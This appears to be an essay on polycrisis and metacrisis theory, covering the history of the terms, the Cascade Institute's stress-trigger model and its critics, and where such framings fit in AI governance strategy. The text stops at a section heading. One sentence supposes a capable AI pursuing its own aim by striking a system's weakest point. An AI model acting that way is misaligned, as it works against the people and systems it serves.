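# Polycrisis, metacrisis and coordination failure in AI governance research

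## What polycrisis, metacrisis and coordination failure mean

Polycrisis and metacrisis are multi-crisis framings, meaning accounts that treat several global risks as one connected problem. These risks include war, climate change, pandemics, financial collapse, and AI that people misuse or lose control of. A polycrisis is a set of crises that act on one another. For example, a war raises the price of grain, the higher price brings down a government, and the next government cannot contain an epidemic. A metacrisis is the underlying cause that, on some accounts, all the separate crises share. Writers usually look for that cause in coordination failures and in culture. Neither framing began in the study of AI.

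### How "polycrisis" travelled from Paris to Davos

The word "polycrisis" dates to 1993, when the French sociologist Edgar Morin and Anne Brigitte Kern published *Terre-Patrie*. English-language accounts, such as the newsletter essay *Have you heard about "the polycrisis," yet?*, usually date it to 1999, the year the book appeared in English as *Homeland Earth*. *Where the danger lies*, an obituary of Morin (Patel, 2026), traces the word to a subheading in the French original. The Spanish version of the book's third chapter, *La agonía planetaria* (Morin and Kern, 1993), has that subheading ("La policrisis") and, a few pages later, describes the world's polycrises as interlaced and inseparable.

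In *From Crisology to Polycrisis*, a preprint on the history of the concept, Mesnil Duprat (2026) compared the French and English editions of the book and found that the translator had changed the noun to an adjective, "polycrisical", and had dropped it from the later passage. The first change may be smaller than it sounds, since the Spanish edition also uses an adjective in the text of the section and keeps the noun for the heading. Still, the English edition conveyed the idea more clearly than the term.

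Morin and Kern wanted to rank the world's problems so that the biggest could get attention first. Their best candidate was the uncontrolled advance of science and technology, which they thought drove the problems of economic development and had set off both population growth and the ecological threat. But they argued that controlling technology today would not undo those problems, and that technology and civilisation depend on each other. They also described loops in which loss of faith in the future feeds nationalism, nationalism feeds economic disorder, and economic disorder feeds the break-up of states, with each effect acting back on its causes. They therefore gave up the ranking and concluded that no single problem stands above the rest, and that the most vital problem is the way the problems are interconnected.

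The sustainability scholar Mark Swilling took up the word "polycrisis" in 2013 for crises in the global political economy that multiply one another's damage. Jean-Claude Juncker, then president of the European Commission, brought it into politics. He gave his *Speech by President Jean-Claude Juncker at the Annual General Meeting* (2016) to Greek business leaders in Athens on 21 June, two days before the British referendum on leaving the European Union. He said that security threats, the refugee crisis and the referendum had arrived together and "also feed each other". He presented polycrisis as a Greek word he had often used.

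In *Polycrisis*, a newsletter of October 2022, the economic historian Adam Tooze recalls coming across Juncker's phrase in 2017 and liking the prefix, because "poly" pointed to many different troubles without naming a dominant one. That month he also launched a Financial Times column with *Welcome to the world of the polycrisis* (Tooze, 2022), which defines a polycrisis as a situation in which disparate shocks interact "so that the whole is even more overwhelming than the sum of the parts". Tooze argued that in the 1970s a worried person could still blame one thing, such as late capitalism or too much economic growth, and could therefore imagine one cure. After fifteen years of assorted shocks, he thought, neither a single cause nor a single cure was believable any more.

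He saw the obvious objection that economic development might be the single cause of all the crises. In his newsletter, he replies that the crises are too varied for that and that nobody really understands what development is. The second reply is weaker, because people can correctly identify a cause without understanding it well.

Meanwhile, researchers were trying to turn "polycrisis" into a technical term. In April 2022, in a passage that Tooze reproduces, Scott Janzwood and Thomas Homer-Dixon of the Cascade Institute, a Canadian research centre, defined a global polycrisis as three or more interacting systemic risks that could cause a runaway failure of natural and social systems and degrade humanity's prospects irreversibly and catastrophically. The institute's later, milder definition is the causal entanglement of crises in several global systems in ways that significantly degrade humanity's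 prospects. It drops the minimum of three and the words "irreversibly" and "catastrophically", and it covers crises that are already happening rather than risks that might come true. This makes it much easier to hold that the world is already in a polycrisis, as the researchers who use the newer definition do, but it also makes that claim less alarming. The same group has since added a model of slow stresses and sudden triggers to explain how crises become entangled.

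The word "polycrisis" became widely known after the World Economic Forum's meeting at Davos in January 2023, where it was "in the air", according to the Forum's *Can the word ‘polycrisis’ help us make sense of the post-COVID world?* Within weeks, critics were calling it a buzzword. By Mesnil Duprat's count, Google Scholar mentions rose from fewer than 100 a year before 2020 to more than 7,600 in 2025. Over roughly the same period, citations of Morin became less common. In a hand-coded sample of 257 academic texts, every specialist text from 1993 to 2006 cites him, against 6% of those from 2022 to 2024, though the early figure presumably rests on very few texts. In *Polycrisis revisited*, a later newsletter, Tooze writes that he "coined the phrase" in 2022, but his own newsletter of that year credits Juncker and Morin.

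### Where "metacrisis" came from

Several groups arrived at the word "metacrisis" more or less separately, so its history is more scattered than that of "polycrisis". The fullest history, Jonah Wilberg's *Metacrisis*, starts with the Club of Rome, an international group of scientists and business people, which in 1970 wrote of a "meta-system of problems" that nobody could solve piece by piece. The word itself was rare before 2010, and the few authors who used it meant something narrow, such as a political stalemate in the Middle East.

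In 2011 David Lane and van der Leeuw used "meta-crisis" in the wide sense. They argued that the financial, energy and climate crises share an origin in a "social meta-crisis", which comes from the way society organises innovation. They attributed this to an ideology that makes growth through innovation a primary goal of both governments and firms. Later metacrisis theories have the same pattern, a list of crises followed by one underlying cause.

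Two other groups took up the word "metacrisis" around 2015. One was a circle of philosophers trying to combine Ken Wilber's integral theory with Roy Bhaskar's critical realism, two attempts to fit all fields of knowledge into one scheme. In the introduction to their 2015 volume, they preferred "metacrisis" to "polycrisis" because they thought "polycrisis" covered only outward crises (political, economic, ecological) and left out the inward side (how people make meaning, what they believe, their spiritual life). The other group came from theology. John Milbank and Adrian Pabst wrote in 2016 of a "meta-crisis of liberalism" and blamed economic, social and ecological breakdown on a philosophy that treats people as isolated individuals.

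The philosophers had more influence on what followed. Zak Stein, who contributed to the 2015 volume, located the metacrisis in education, by which he meant everything one generation passes on to the next. Jonathan Rowson, who co-founded Perspectiva, mapped it in his 2021 essay *Tasting the Pickle* under four headings (socio-emotional, epistemic, educational and spiritual), though he doubted that anyone could map it properly. Daniel Schmachtenberger, who co-founded two research organisations with Stein, returned the focus to external causes. He uses "generator functions" to mean the structural causes, such as perverse incentives, that he says produce the whole range of catastrophic risks. His video interviews have drawn hundreds of thousands of viewers, and most people who know the word "metacrisis" now probably know it from him.

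Wilberg sorts all these theories by whether they place the root cause in minds and culture or in economic structure. The sorting is helpful, and it also shows that the theorists agree on little beyond the existence of a root cause. Their candidates include innovation policy, liberal philosophy, education and market incentives.

### Links between crises, or a source beneath them

Polycrisis is the claim that crises are linked, and metacrisis is the claim that they share a source. Either can be true without the other. A drought and a war may each raise food prices, and so worsen each other's effects, without having a common cause. Overfishing and antibiotic resistance have a similar source, since in both cases each user gains by taking a little more of something everyone needs, but a collapsing fishery doesn't breed resistant bacteria. Someone who believes crises are linked will want buffers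 that keep one crisis from worsening another, such as grain reserves, while someone who believes they share a source will think buffers treat only the symptoms.

Some writers hardly distinguish the two terms. Nicholas Hedlund, one of the editors of the 2015 volume, later placed the causes of the metacrisis in every dimension of social life, including the psychological, cultural, biological and ecological. Wilberg asks whether anything then separates a metacrisis from a polycrisis, since polycrisis originally meant a system of many interrelated causes. Hedlund answers that his account includes the inner dimensions. That is a real difference, but it concerns which crises to include and leaves open whether they have one origin. The two ideas already overlapped in Morin and Kern's original chapter, which refused to name a number one problem but closed with a "problem of problems", the inability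 of humanity to become humanity, which sounds a lot like a metacrisis.

### Systemic, catastrophic and existential risk

Systemic risk, a term from the study of risk that appears often in these debates, is the risk that a whole system breaks down, rather than one of its parts. A bank that fails because its managers lent foolishly is a failed part, but if the banks that lent to it fail in turn and payments stop across the country, the system has failed. European Union law on AI uses "systemic risk" differently, for dangers from the most capable general-purpose models. A polycrisis goes further than a systemic risk because it involves several systems and the harm is already under way.

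Catastrophic risk is defined by scale. Published thresholds range from the death of 10% of humanity to 25%, or roughly 800 million to two billion people today. Some authors also count the collapse of civilisation. The Covid-19 pandemic, which appears on every list of the current polycrisis, was far below these thresholds.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of another permanent destruction of humanity's long-term potential, such as a tyranny that could never be overthrown. Some polycrisis researchers use the term only for the risk of extinction.

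An asteroid could be an existential risk without having a systemic origin, and most systemic failures, including bank panics, kill few people directly. A polycrisis need not reach either of the higher thresholds. The researchers who define it by significantly degraded prospects have deliberately left that threshold vague, to be refined later. Good evidence that today's crises are entangled is therefore not by itself evidence that the entanglement could end civilisation. Anyone who argues from one to the other needs to explain the steps in between.

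### Coordination failure

In these debates, a coordination failure loosely means a situation in which people would all gain from acting together but end up with a result they all think is worse. The school run shows how this can happen without anyone being stupid or malicious. Cars fill the street outside a primary school every morning, so parents think it is too dangerous for their children to walk and drive them instead, which adds to the traffic. Nearly all of them would prefer a quiet street with children on foot, but no parent can bring that about alone. One fewer car would leave the street about as dangerous as before, and that parent's child would now be walking along it.

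Game theorists use "coordination failure" more strictly. They distinguish cases where people would switch if they could trust the others to switch too from cases where each would do better by cheating even then, while the loose sense of the term covers both.

A multipolar trap is the competitive version of coordination failure, in which many actors each feel pushed to give up something they all value. The blogger Scott Alexander popularised the term in his 2014 essay *Meditations on Moloch*, and "Moloch" has been a nickname for such traps ever since. As Wilberg retells it, competitors who sacrifice the shared value gain an edge, those who refuse drop out, and the survivors end up in about the same relative positions as before, without the thing they gave up. Economists had long known the mechanism. Alexander added the suggestion that it runs through the whole of history and lies behind the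 largest risks, and Schmachtenberger adopted that idea. Metacrisis theorists like him see coordination failure as a large part of the root cause. In a theory of polycrisis, it has a smaller role as one of the ways trouble spreads from one crisis to the next. For example, governments that fell out over a war will cooperate badly on a pandemic.

### Where these ideas would enter AI governance research

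AI governance is the study and practice of the rules, institutions and incentives that shape how people build and use AI. Researchers commonly divide the work into four kinds. Government policy covers laws, regulators and treaties. Industry governance covers what AI companies do themselves, such as which tests they run before releasing a model and who inside the company can stop a release. Field-building means finding, training and funding people to do the other kinds of work. Strategy research is the preliminary work of figuring out which dangers matter most, how they might come about, and where effort would do the most good.

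Only strategy research has an obvious use for a multi-crisis framing. Someone drafting a rule that requires companies to report serious AI incidents has to decide what counts as an incident, who must report it, how fast, and what happens to a company that doesn't. If she became convinced that AI risk and climate change share a cultural root, she wouldn't change any clause of her draft. The same goes for someone designing a company's release tests or running a fellowship for young researchers. They all work on problems that somebody has already chosen, and a framing of all global risks is relevant to choosing which problems to work on.

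The boundary is not strict. An official who plans for emergencies might want to know how an AI failure could spread to the power grid or the banks. A map of the specific links would help her, but the general claim that crises are entangled does not provide one. Metacrisis theorists rarely develop detailed proposals for governments or companies.

If polycrisis theory is right, the strategist should ask whether a war or a financial crash would make reckless use of AI more likely, and whether preventing one might do more for AI safety than more work on AI itself. If metacrisis theory is right, her worry would be that solving the AI problem alone would leave its source in place, and that the same source could produce another dangerous technology.

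## How one crisis spreads to another: the causal theory of polycrisis

A theory of polycrisis has to explain how a crisis in one global system leads to a crisis in another. The most developed attempt comes from the Cascade Institute and several European researchers. In *Global polycrisis*, Lawrence, Homer-Dixon and colleagues (2024) first describe a crisis in a single system and then examine how several systems in crisis affect one another.

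### Stress, trigger and crisis

A system, in their sense, is a set of connected parts that together do something they could not do separately, as farms, ships, traders and shops together feed people. It changes constantly but stays within limits because some of its processes counteract change. For example, when wheat becomes expensive, farmers plant more of it and the price falls. The authors call this usual range of conditions an equilibrium and picture it as a ball rolling about in a basin. The ball's position represents the system's state, and the deeper the basin, the harder it is to knock the ball out.

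Stresses are slow pressures, such as growing debt, widening inequality or a warming climate, that build up over years or decades. They make the basin shallower by weakening the processes that keep the system stable. A trigger is a fast event, such as a bankruptcy, an uprising or a jump in the price of grain, that pushes the ball. The authors put a multiplication sign between stress and trigger because they think that a crisis needs both and that a trigger multiplies the effect of existing stresses. The sign is figurative, since neither quantity has a unit.

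The crisis is the period when the ball has left its basin and has not yet settled anywhere. To count as a crisis, the change must also be fairly sudden and seriously harm many people. If the ball rolls back into the old basin and the basin is still shallow, another crisis will probably follow. If it drops into a new basin, the system has changed for a long time, though not necessarily for the better. Slavery and imperialism were stable for long stretches of history, so on this definition the suffering they caused while working as usual was not a crisis.

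A threshold is the rim of the basin. A system can absorb one shock after another with little visible change and then give way to a shock no larger than the others, because stress has lowered the rim. Hysteresis means that to reverse the change, the stress has to fall below the level that triggered it. The textbook case is a shallow lake. Suppose its water turns from clear to green once the surrounding farms let 100 tonnes of fertiliser a year run into it. Cutting the run-off to 99 tonnes won't clear the water, because the plants that kept it clear have died, and the run-off may have to fall to 40 tonnes before they grow back.

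Lawrence and colleagues go further and hold that such flips generally cannot be reversed. Not every crisis involves a flip, though. In the Covid-19 pandemic, the ball returned to its old basin, but the basin was shallower than before. *Global Systemic Stresses* (Lawrence, Shipman and Collins, 2025), a later report by members of the same group, identifies the trigger as the virus's jump to humans and includes among the stresses fast global transport, growing contact between people and wild animals, and run-down hospitals. Health systems were in turmoil for a couple of years and then went back to roughly where they had been, with more exhausted staff and more misinformation about vaccines.

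The model is much easier to apply after a crisis than before one, because nobody can see how deep a basin is. It also risks being circular. If every shock that led to a crisis counts as a trigger, and the crisis itself counts as proof of stress, then no case could contradict the model. Lawrence, Shipman and Collins offer a partial solution. They say a weakened system should take more time and money to recover from shocks, which an observer could measure before a crisis. They also claim that as long as stresses keep worsening, some trigger will almost inevitably come along. That may well be true, but the claim has no time limit, so a decade without a crisis would not count against it.

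Other polycrisis researchers reject the idea of equilibrium. In *Understanding Polycrisis*, Mark, Holder and colleagues object that societies and ecosystems are always changing, so it may be unclear what they have departed from. They define a crisis as a period of high and usually rising risk in which somebody must make an urgent decision. The Cuban missile crisis fits this definition, but it is an awkward case for one that requires large-scale harm, because the feared war never came. Defining crises by risk has the practical advantage of including them while the harm can still be prevented, but it makes them harder to identify, because people can dispute a risk more easily than a death toll.

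### The financial crisis of 2008

The theory's worked example is the global financial crisis. In the years before it, institutions around the world traded more and more securities based on overpriced housing, and few buyers could tell what the securities contained. Major banks held one another's instruments, so a loss at one weakened the others. In the model's terms, these stresses had been making the basin shallower for years, while the ball sat near the bottom and everything looked fine.

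In *Are we headed toward a “polycrisis”?* (2023), an article otherwise sceptical about polycrisis, the political scientist Daniel Drezner describes one way the collapse of the investment bank Lehman Brothers in September 2008 spread through the financial system. The oldest money market fund in the United States had put some of its money into Lehman to earn a slightly higher return, a connection few observers knew about. Savers thought of such funds as nearly riskless. When Lehman failed, the fund had to value its shares at less than a dollar, which had been unthinkable, and credit markets everywhere seized up.

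The crisis ended when central banks rescued the big commercial banks, cut interest rates sharply and poured money into their economies. Those economies then settled into a new stable state of weak demand, low growth and exceptionally low interest rates, which lasted until the pandemic.

This is a clear account of 2008, but it doesn't test the model, because the authors chose a case they already understood and economists had told much the same story without referring to basins. The model's more interesting implication is that if the United States government had saved Lehman, some other failure would probably have done the same damage a few months later, since the model places most of the danger in the stresses. The authors call the habit of focusing on the trigger instead "trigger fixation". Their example is Canada's record wildfire season in 2023, when several politicians blamed lightning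 and careless campers and refused to discuss the changing climate that had dried out the forests. Researchers can check the claim for wildfires by comparing what lightning does in wet and dry years, but they can't rerun 2008 with Lehman saved.

### What travels between systems

According to Lawrence and colleagues, trouble in finance combined with tight oil supplies and long-standing strains in food production, and the results included higher food prices and political unrest. For one system to upset another like this, something has to pass between them. Lawrence and colleagues call these things "vectors" and list four: energy, matter, information and biota, meaning living things such as viruses and insects. Information here includes money, laws, ideologies and computer code as well as news. A hurricane involves all four vectors. It delivers energy as wind and matter as floodwater, the floodwater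 breeds disease, and reports of the disaster may start a panic. A crisis can also begin when a vector stops arriving, as when the power fails in a cold winter.

Vectors travel along conduits, which include shipping routes, pipelines, power grids, telephone networks, supply chains and banking links, as well as natural connections such as ocean currents. The categories of energy, matter and information don't rule out much, since almost everything that happens involves at least one of them. But anyone who uses them to claim that one crisis caused another has to say what travelled and by what route.

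A vector also does more damage when the things it reaches are alike. In *Why so much is going wrong at the same time*, Homer-Dixon compares the world to a field of corn. The stalks stand close together, so blight spreads easily, and because they are genetically identical, what kills one will kill the next. He argues that banks with similar assets, factories with standard parts and computers with the same operating system are vulnerable in the same way. Connection alone need not be dangerous, since corn blight would not harm the beans in an equally crowded field of mixed crops.

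### Common stresses, dominoes and feedback

Lawrence and colleagues describe six ways that stresses, triggers and crises in different systems can affect one another, and group most of these under three pathways.

A common stress is a slow pressure that weakens two or more systems at once. An ageing population needs more health care and leaves fewer workers to pay for it, so hospitals and public finances both become fragile. They may then fail at about the same time even if neither failure affects the other. The authors add that systems can also share a trigger. For example, Russia's invasion of Ukraine and the sanctions that followed set off crises in energy and food.

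Domino effects run one way. For example, the pandemic led governments to spend heavily, and the spending helped set off inflation. A stress can also start a domino effect before there is any crisis. A warming climate disrupts habitats, which brings unfamiliar animals closer to people and makes a new virus more likely to cross over.

Feedback occurs when a change has effects that reinforce or counteract it. For example, a pandemic overwhelms hospitals, which then treat fewer patients and infect some of them, making the pandemic worse. Engineers and ecologists call this positive feedback because it reinforces the original change. Negative feedback counteracts the change, as when high wheat prices lead farmers to plant more, which lowers prices. Newspapers often use the two terms the other way round, which confuses some of the debate about polycrisis.

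Distinguishing the pathways matters because they need different remedies. Buffers can stop a domino effect and may break a feedback loop, but they do nothing about a common stress, which reaches each system directly. Including common stresses also brings the theory closer to metacrisis than the contrast between polycrisis as linked crises and metacrisis as a shared source suggests. Lawrence, Shipman and Collins list 14 global stresses, each affecting several of nine global systems, which implies that crises share many sources, in different combinations.

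The authors took the three pathways from ecology, where Rocha and colleagues had compared thirty kinds of abrupt change in ecosystems. Ecosystems and governments have little in common, though, and the authors present their scheme as hypotheses to investigate. Other researchers have begun applying systemic-risk methods to recent cases, including the food and energy crises examined in *A systemic risk assessment methodological framework for the global polycrisis* (2025).

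### When cooperation is part of the loop

The feedback with the most bearing on coordination failure begins with economic turmoil. Inflation, debt or shortages of food or fuel create widespread grievances, which populist leaders use to win power and weaken the rule of law. These leaders blame foreigners and minorities, promote nationalism and try to separate their economies from the world economy, which usually makes the turmoil worse. Lawrence and colleagues think the leaders often benefit from this, because they can blame foreigners and internal enemies for the new hardship too. The authors' examples from the last decade are Venezuela, Nicaragua, Russia, Turkey, Zimbabwe, Myanmar and Sri Lanka. Sri Lanka is an odd choice, since its economic collapse in 2022 drove the president from office.

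A second loop runs between countries. Governments of this kind take less part in international institutions and cooperate less, so everyone loses some of the gains from trade, and the turmoil deepens at home and abroad. Weaker cooperation also slows action on climate change. The paper suggests that more extreme weather would then push more migrants towards richer countries, where their arrival would strengthen the same nationalism, and that this could lead to violence against refugees and eventually to wars over water and food.

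Here coordination failure is both an effect and a cause. Each government would do better if they all kept trading and cutting emissions together, but each withdrawal makes staying less attractive to the others. Parents who fail to coordinate the school run could still do so next term if somebody organised them, whereas in the authors' loop, failure damages the institutions countries would use to organise a recovery.

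The early steps of the loop have many historical examples. The later ones, from weather to migration to war, are much less certain, and the authors concede that they are speculative. The diagrams also show only loops that make things worse. The authors say the next step is to add loops that dampen a crisis, but leaving them out is a large omission in a theory about whether crises will spiral.

They have since tried to put the pieces together in a model of 11 global systems, which Homer-Dixon (2025) describes in *Polycrisis Core Model v2.5*. The model was built by cross-impact balance analysis, in which people judge how strongly each possible state of one system favours or discourages each possible state of the others, and a computer then looks for combinations of states that are consistent with one another. This can reveal consequences of the judgements that nobody had noticed, but it cannot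 make the judgements correct. Homer-Dixon introduces the model by admitting that "we don't really understand the causal mechanisms driving this phenomenon", more than a year after the paper whose subtitle refers to those mechanisms.

### Where AI fits

*Global polycrisis* mentions AI in one sentence of its argument, in a list of global systems undergoing radical change at the same time. It describes AI as revolutionising the information system, with unclear but probably unprecedented effects on employment, decision making and security. The paper leaves AI out of its list of the crises that make up the current polycrisis, its examples of stresses and its feedback loops. Other writing on the theory mentions the emergence of super-intelligent AI, alongside an asteroid strike, as an example of a threat that existential risk researchers often treat as coming from outside the world's systems.

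By the following year, AI had a larger place. Lawrence, Shipman and Collins include the "propagation of artificial intelligence" among their 14 stresses because, they say, AI's capabilities are outpacing its governance. The channels they list are lost jobs, cyberattacks, misinformation, demand for resources and arms races. By their count, it affects six of the nine systems, including infrastructure, the economy, energy and food. The Cascade Institute has also published a report by Collins on the risks that AI and data centres pose to Canadian financial institutions.

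Whether AI acts as a stress, a trigger or a conduit affects which remedy is suitable, as an invented case shows. Suppose that over ten years most of the world's banks come to rely on the same two or three AI models to decide whom to lend to. That dependence is a stress, which grows slowly and makes the banks more likely to make the same errors. A regulator might track how many banks use each model and require some variety. Then a faulty update makes one of the models refuse nearly every loan. The update is a trigger. Testing would catch some faulty updates, but the regulator would have to assume that one will eventually get through, and would want each bank to have staff who could still make loans without the software. Finally, suppose that AI agents trading for the banks react to the sudden lack of credit by selling shares in several countries within seconds. Here AI is a conduit, and the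 natural remedy is a rule that halts trading when prices fall too fast.

AI is a stress, a trigger and a conduit in this example, so it makes little sense to ask which of these AI is in general. The labels suit particular processes and events. "Conduit" fits least well, because an AI system often changes the information it passes on instead of just carrying it.

The causal theory of polycrisis treats triggers as largely random, like the lightning that starts a forest fire, so it hardly fits one kind of AI risk. A capable AI pursuing its own aim, or a person using one as a weapon, might well look for the weakest point in a system and strike there. Tracking slow stresses would then be a poor guide to the danger. The theory is better suited to AI that disrupts societies through widespread use. Philosophers have since asked whether several kinds of AI harm could interact until they amounted to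 a catastrophe.

### Is it just history happening?

At Davos in January 2023, the historian Niall Ferguson dismissed polycrisis as "just history happening". Drezner, who is a little more sympathetic to the concept, offers some support for Ferguson's remark. A major European war, a pandemic, inflation, new illiberal movements and democracies turning inward would describe the early 1920s almost as well as the early 2020s. The First World War even helped the 1918 influenza spread, through troop movements and censorship.

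A precise definition answers most of this objection. Lawrence and colleagues define a polycrisis by how crises interact, and their definition does not require it to be unprecedented. They say the present one is not the first, and cite the oil shocks of the 1970s and the years 2008–9 as earlier examples. The 1920s would qualify too. Calling something history does not explain how it happened, and the influenza example is a clear case of a domino effect.

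The authors also claim that the current polycrisis is unprecedented in important ways, and Ferguson's criticism is stronger here. Homer-Dixon defends the claim with four measures. Human energy use has grown sixfold since 1950. The Earth now takes in at least 0.9 watts per square metre more than it gives off. The human population has quadrupled in about a century, to eight billion people with a combined mass of nearly 400 million tonnes. People are also far better connected. Between 1980 and 2020, air freight grew sixfold and the share of people using the internet rose from almost zero to 60%. The value of world trade in goods rose twelvefold between 1980 and 2022, though part of that rise is inflation because the figure is in current prices. Homer-Dixon points out that cholera took years to travel the world in the nineteenth century and influenza took months in 1918, while a new pathogen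 now takes weeks.

These figures show that the world has changed enormously, but not that crises now set one another off more often, which is the claim at issue here. Better connections can also help contain crises, because they carry vaccines, emergency loans and grain. The most direct evidence is mixed at best. Delannoy, Verzier and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of the polycrisis*, studied shocks to individual countries between 1970 and 2019 and found that after 2000 their co-occurrence levelled off or declined in every region. One would expect the opposite if crises were becoming steadily more synchronised. The finding doesn't refute the theory, because the data stop just before Covid-19 and the invasion of Ukraine, and they count shocks to countries, while the theory concerns global systems. But anyone who claims that synchronisation is growing needs to explain the finding.

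### Does the word add anything?

In The Business Standard's *So we’re in a polycrisis. Is that even a thing?*, the Bloomberg columnist Andreas Kluth traces many of the same links between crises as polycrisis researchers do, from climate change to pandemics to inflation to populism, but questions whether the idea is new. He argues that people already had names for such things, including feedback loops and tipping points, and that many causes combined to bring down Rome. He thinks the word "polycrisis" mainly expresses the distress of people who have noticed how little they understand. He advises people to pick a crisis they know something about and get back to work on it.

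He is largely right about novelty. Rakowski et al. (2025) grant that the idea of crises occurring together and interacting is not new, and that historians have long explained the decline of empires this way. Lawrence and colleagues also acknowledge that they built their theory from existing work, mostly on systemic risk and abrupt change in ecosystems. They add a common vocabulary for cases that specialists in finance, health and climate would otherwise describe separately. This vocabulary is useful if it leads researchers to find links they would have missed, and they might look for links like the money market fund that had lent to Lehman. So far, researchers have mostly used the theory to redescribe links that others found.

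Aeon's *The case for polycrisis as a keyword of our interconnected times* defends the term against Ferguson and Drezner by denying that a word needs a single clear meaning to be useful. That may be a fair defence of a word in public debate, but it would not work for a causal theory, which has to specify which cases it covers. Researchers quoted in the Stockholm Resilience Centre's *New study ahead of Davos* (2026) are closer to Kluth's position, as they worry that casual use will turn the term into a cliché.

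Kluth's practical advice is harder to accept as a general rule. The authors reply that governments which treat crises one at a time may relieve one by making another worse. For example, a government that burns more coal to get through a gas shortage adds to climate change. But the authors overstate when they write that the crises in a polycrisis cannot be resolved individually. Kluth mentions mRNA vaccines, which did a great deal against Covid-19 without anybody first dealing with inflation or the war in Ukraine. Whether specialists can safely work alone depends on how strongly each crisis is linked to others, and neither side has measured those links.

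### Feedbacks that may not exist

Drezner's main objection is to the proposed mechanism by which crises spread. Polycrisis theorists say the world's systems are so complex that nobody can predict what a shock will do, yet they expect a crisis in one system to make matters worse in others. Drezner thinks these claims are in tension, because if the effects are unpredictable, some crises should relieve others.

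He gives two examples from the year before he wrote. China's "zero Covid" lockdowns severely slowed its economy, and the fall in Chinese demand kept world inflation from getting worse. Russia cut its energy exports to Europe to punish it for helping Ukraine, but a very mild autumn and winter, to which climate change probably contributed, left Europe with plenty of energy in reserve. He also cites the economist Noah Smith, who argued that the world's economy and politics have many mechanisms that counteract shocks. The shortages of container ships and computer chips in 2021 had become gluts by early 2023.

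The authors reply that one crisis may occasionally dampen another, but that the real danger lies in cases where each keeps making the other worse. They also call harmful feedback "certainly not inevitable". This is a sensible reason to pay attention to amplifying feedback, but it doesn't support the claim, which is part of their definition, that interacting crises usually do more harm than the same crises would separately. To know what usually happens, one would also have to count the cases where the interaction dampens a crisis or fades out.

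Drezner's examples don't settle the dispute either, because there are only two and one of them may have had opposing effects. The pandemic lowered prices by reducing Chinese demand, but, as Homer-Dixon emphasises, it also raised them by disrupting supply chains. Researchers would have to estimate both effects to find out which was larger, then do the same for a sample of crises that weren't chosen to make the point. Until then, the objection stands, and a more precise definition can't answer it because the dispute is empirical.

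Drezner also calls the theory neo-Malthusian, after Thomas Malthus, who predicted that population would outgrow the food supply. He notes that Homer-Dixon has argued for decades that scarce resources lead to violence, and that later research has offered little support for this. The authors call this a misrepresentation, and it does misdescribe the stress and trigger model, most of which would work just as well if resources were plentiful. The financial crisis, for example, had nothing to do with overpopulation. Still, Drezner's reading is understandable, because Homer-Dixon's own measures of novelty include population and energy consumption.

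### Capitalism and the missing culprits

Critics on the left have the opposite complaint, that the crises have one cause and the theory hides it. In *Whose Polycrisis?* (Resilience, 2023), the development researcher Farwa Sial quotes the Cascade Institute's definition and calls such definitions "bereft of any identifiable agency". If there are many crises, she asks, who are the many perpetrators? She points to energy companies that made enormous profits from the war in Ukraine and to international banks whose speculation, she argues, was raising food prices before the invasion. In her view, wars, pandemics and climate breakdown are intrinsic to capitalism, and treating them as separate shocks that happen to interact obscures capitalism's responsibility for them.

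She also asks why one European war should count as a global crisis when the "War on Terror" devastated whole countries for two decades without anybody announcing a polycrisis. One answer within the theory is that Russia and Ukraine export gas and grain to much of the world, so a war between them spreads through conduits that a war in Afghanistan doesn't reach. But this answer supports her point. For a ten-year-old in Afghanistan, Yemen or Haiti, she writes, the world has always been like this. The authors' definition requires a sudden departure from normal conditions, so it leaves out people whose normal conditions are terrible. Its precision makes this worse, because a vaguer term could have included them. The authors recognise that every definition of crisis affects whose problems get attention.

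Lawrence and colleagues concede that talk of systems can hide the people who benefit from them, but reply that it can also reveal how those people came to have power and why the rules suit them. They also blame neoliberal policy, which they say opened markets and stripped away social and environmental safeguards, making the world economy more uniform, more tightly connected and more prone to crisis. But their model has no category for decisions. It classes the invasion of Ukraine, which a few men planned, as a trigger, along with a virus that nobody planned. A historian, or anyone trying to prevent another invasion, would want to know why those men ordered it and who could have stopped them.

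Later writers disagree about Sial's claim that capitalism is the single cause. *Capitalism, complexity, and polycrisis* agrees with her that accounts of polycrisis underplay capitalism but argues that the two approaches can be combined. Bieler (2026), in *Dissecting the Polycrisis, Charting the Conceptual Terrain of Enquiry*, separates fundamental crises from the more visible ones that express them. Palley (2026), in *Capitalism and the Polycrisis*, asks whether the crises are "bad apples", unrelated to one another, or the products of a "bad barrel", the economic system. This leaves out the Cascade Institute's position that the crises are systemic and have many causes.

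Capitalism could appear in the stress and trigger model as a stress common to every system. Anyone who makes this argument would have to show that crises are rarer or milder where capitalism is weaker. The Soviet Union produced the Chernobyl disaster and drained most of the Aral Sea without private capital, so capitalism is at least not the only system that produces such disasters.

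## The claim that global risks share one root: metacrisis theory

Metacrisis theorists, like critics who blame capitalism for the polycrisis, look for a single cause. Daniel Schmachtenberger, the best known of these theorists, blames rivalry combined with technology, and thinks capitalism is only one case of it. His explanation covers armies and empires as well as markets. The Soviet Union's environmental disasters fit this explanation because the Soviet Union was competing as hard as other powers.

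### Schmachtenberger's argument

He has made his case mostly in interviews and short web pages, which leave some assembly to the reader. Put together, it has four premises:

1. People, companies and states compete in ways that let one side win at the expense of the others, or of something they all share.
2. Technology keeps increasing the power with which they compete, and nobody can stop it.
3. This competition damages the natural and social systems that everyone depends on, and the damage grows with the power.
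4. The incentives of the present civilisation reward the damage and corrupt the laws meant to restrain it, so the system as a whole works against what people value.

He concludes that civilisation will destroy itself unless it removes these causes, and that preventing one catastrophe at a time leaves only a little time before the next.

The shortest version of this claim is *Solving The Generator Functions Of Existential Risk*, a statement on the Civilization Emerging website. It traces all human-made catastrophic and existential risks to two structural causes, or generator functions. One is rivalry multiplied by technology. The other is that human-built systems such as factories and power grids, which can't repair themselves, use up the living systems that can. The statement attributes both causes to a mismatch between science and ethics. People can use science to predict reliably what their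 actions will cause, but they have no equally reliable ethics for choosing among those actions, so by default they try to win.

He is slightly more cautious in *Critical Factors*, Civilization Emerging's outline of catastrophic risks, where he attributes "[almost] all" of them to shared generator functions, such as perverse incentives, broken feedback loops and short-term decision making. In a 2023 interview quoted in the blog post *What Might Have Been*, he names another cause, "human intelligence, unbound by wisdom". He may mean all these as levels of one explanation. But a theory of a single root ought to be clearer about what the root is, because remedying perverse incentives would require very different measures from remedying a lack of wisdom.

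### Why rivalry becomes dangerous

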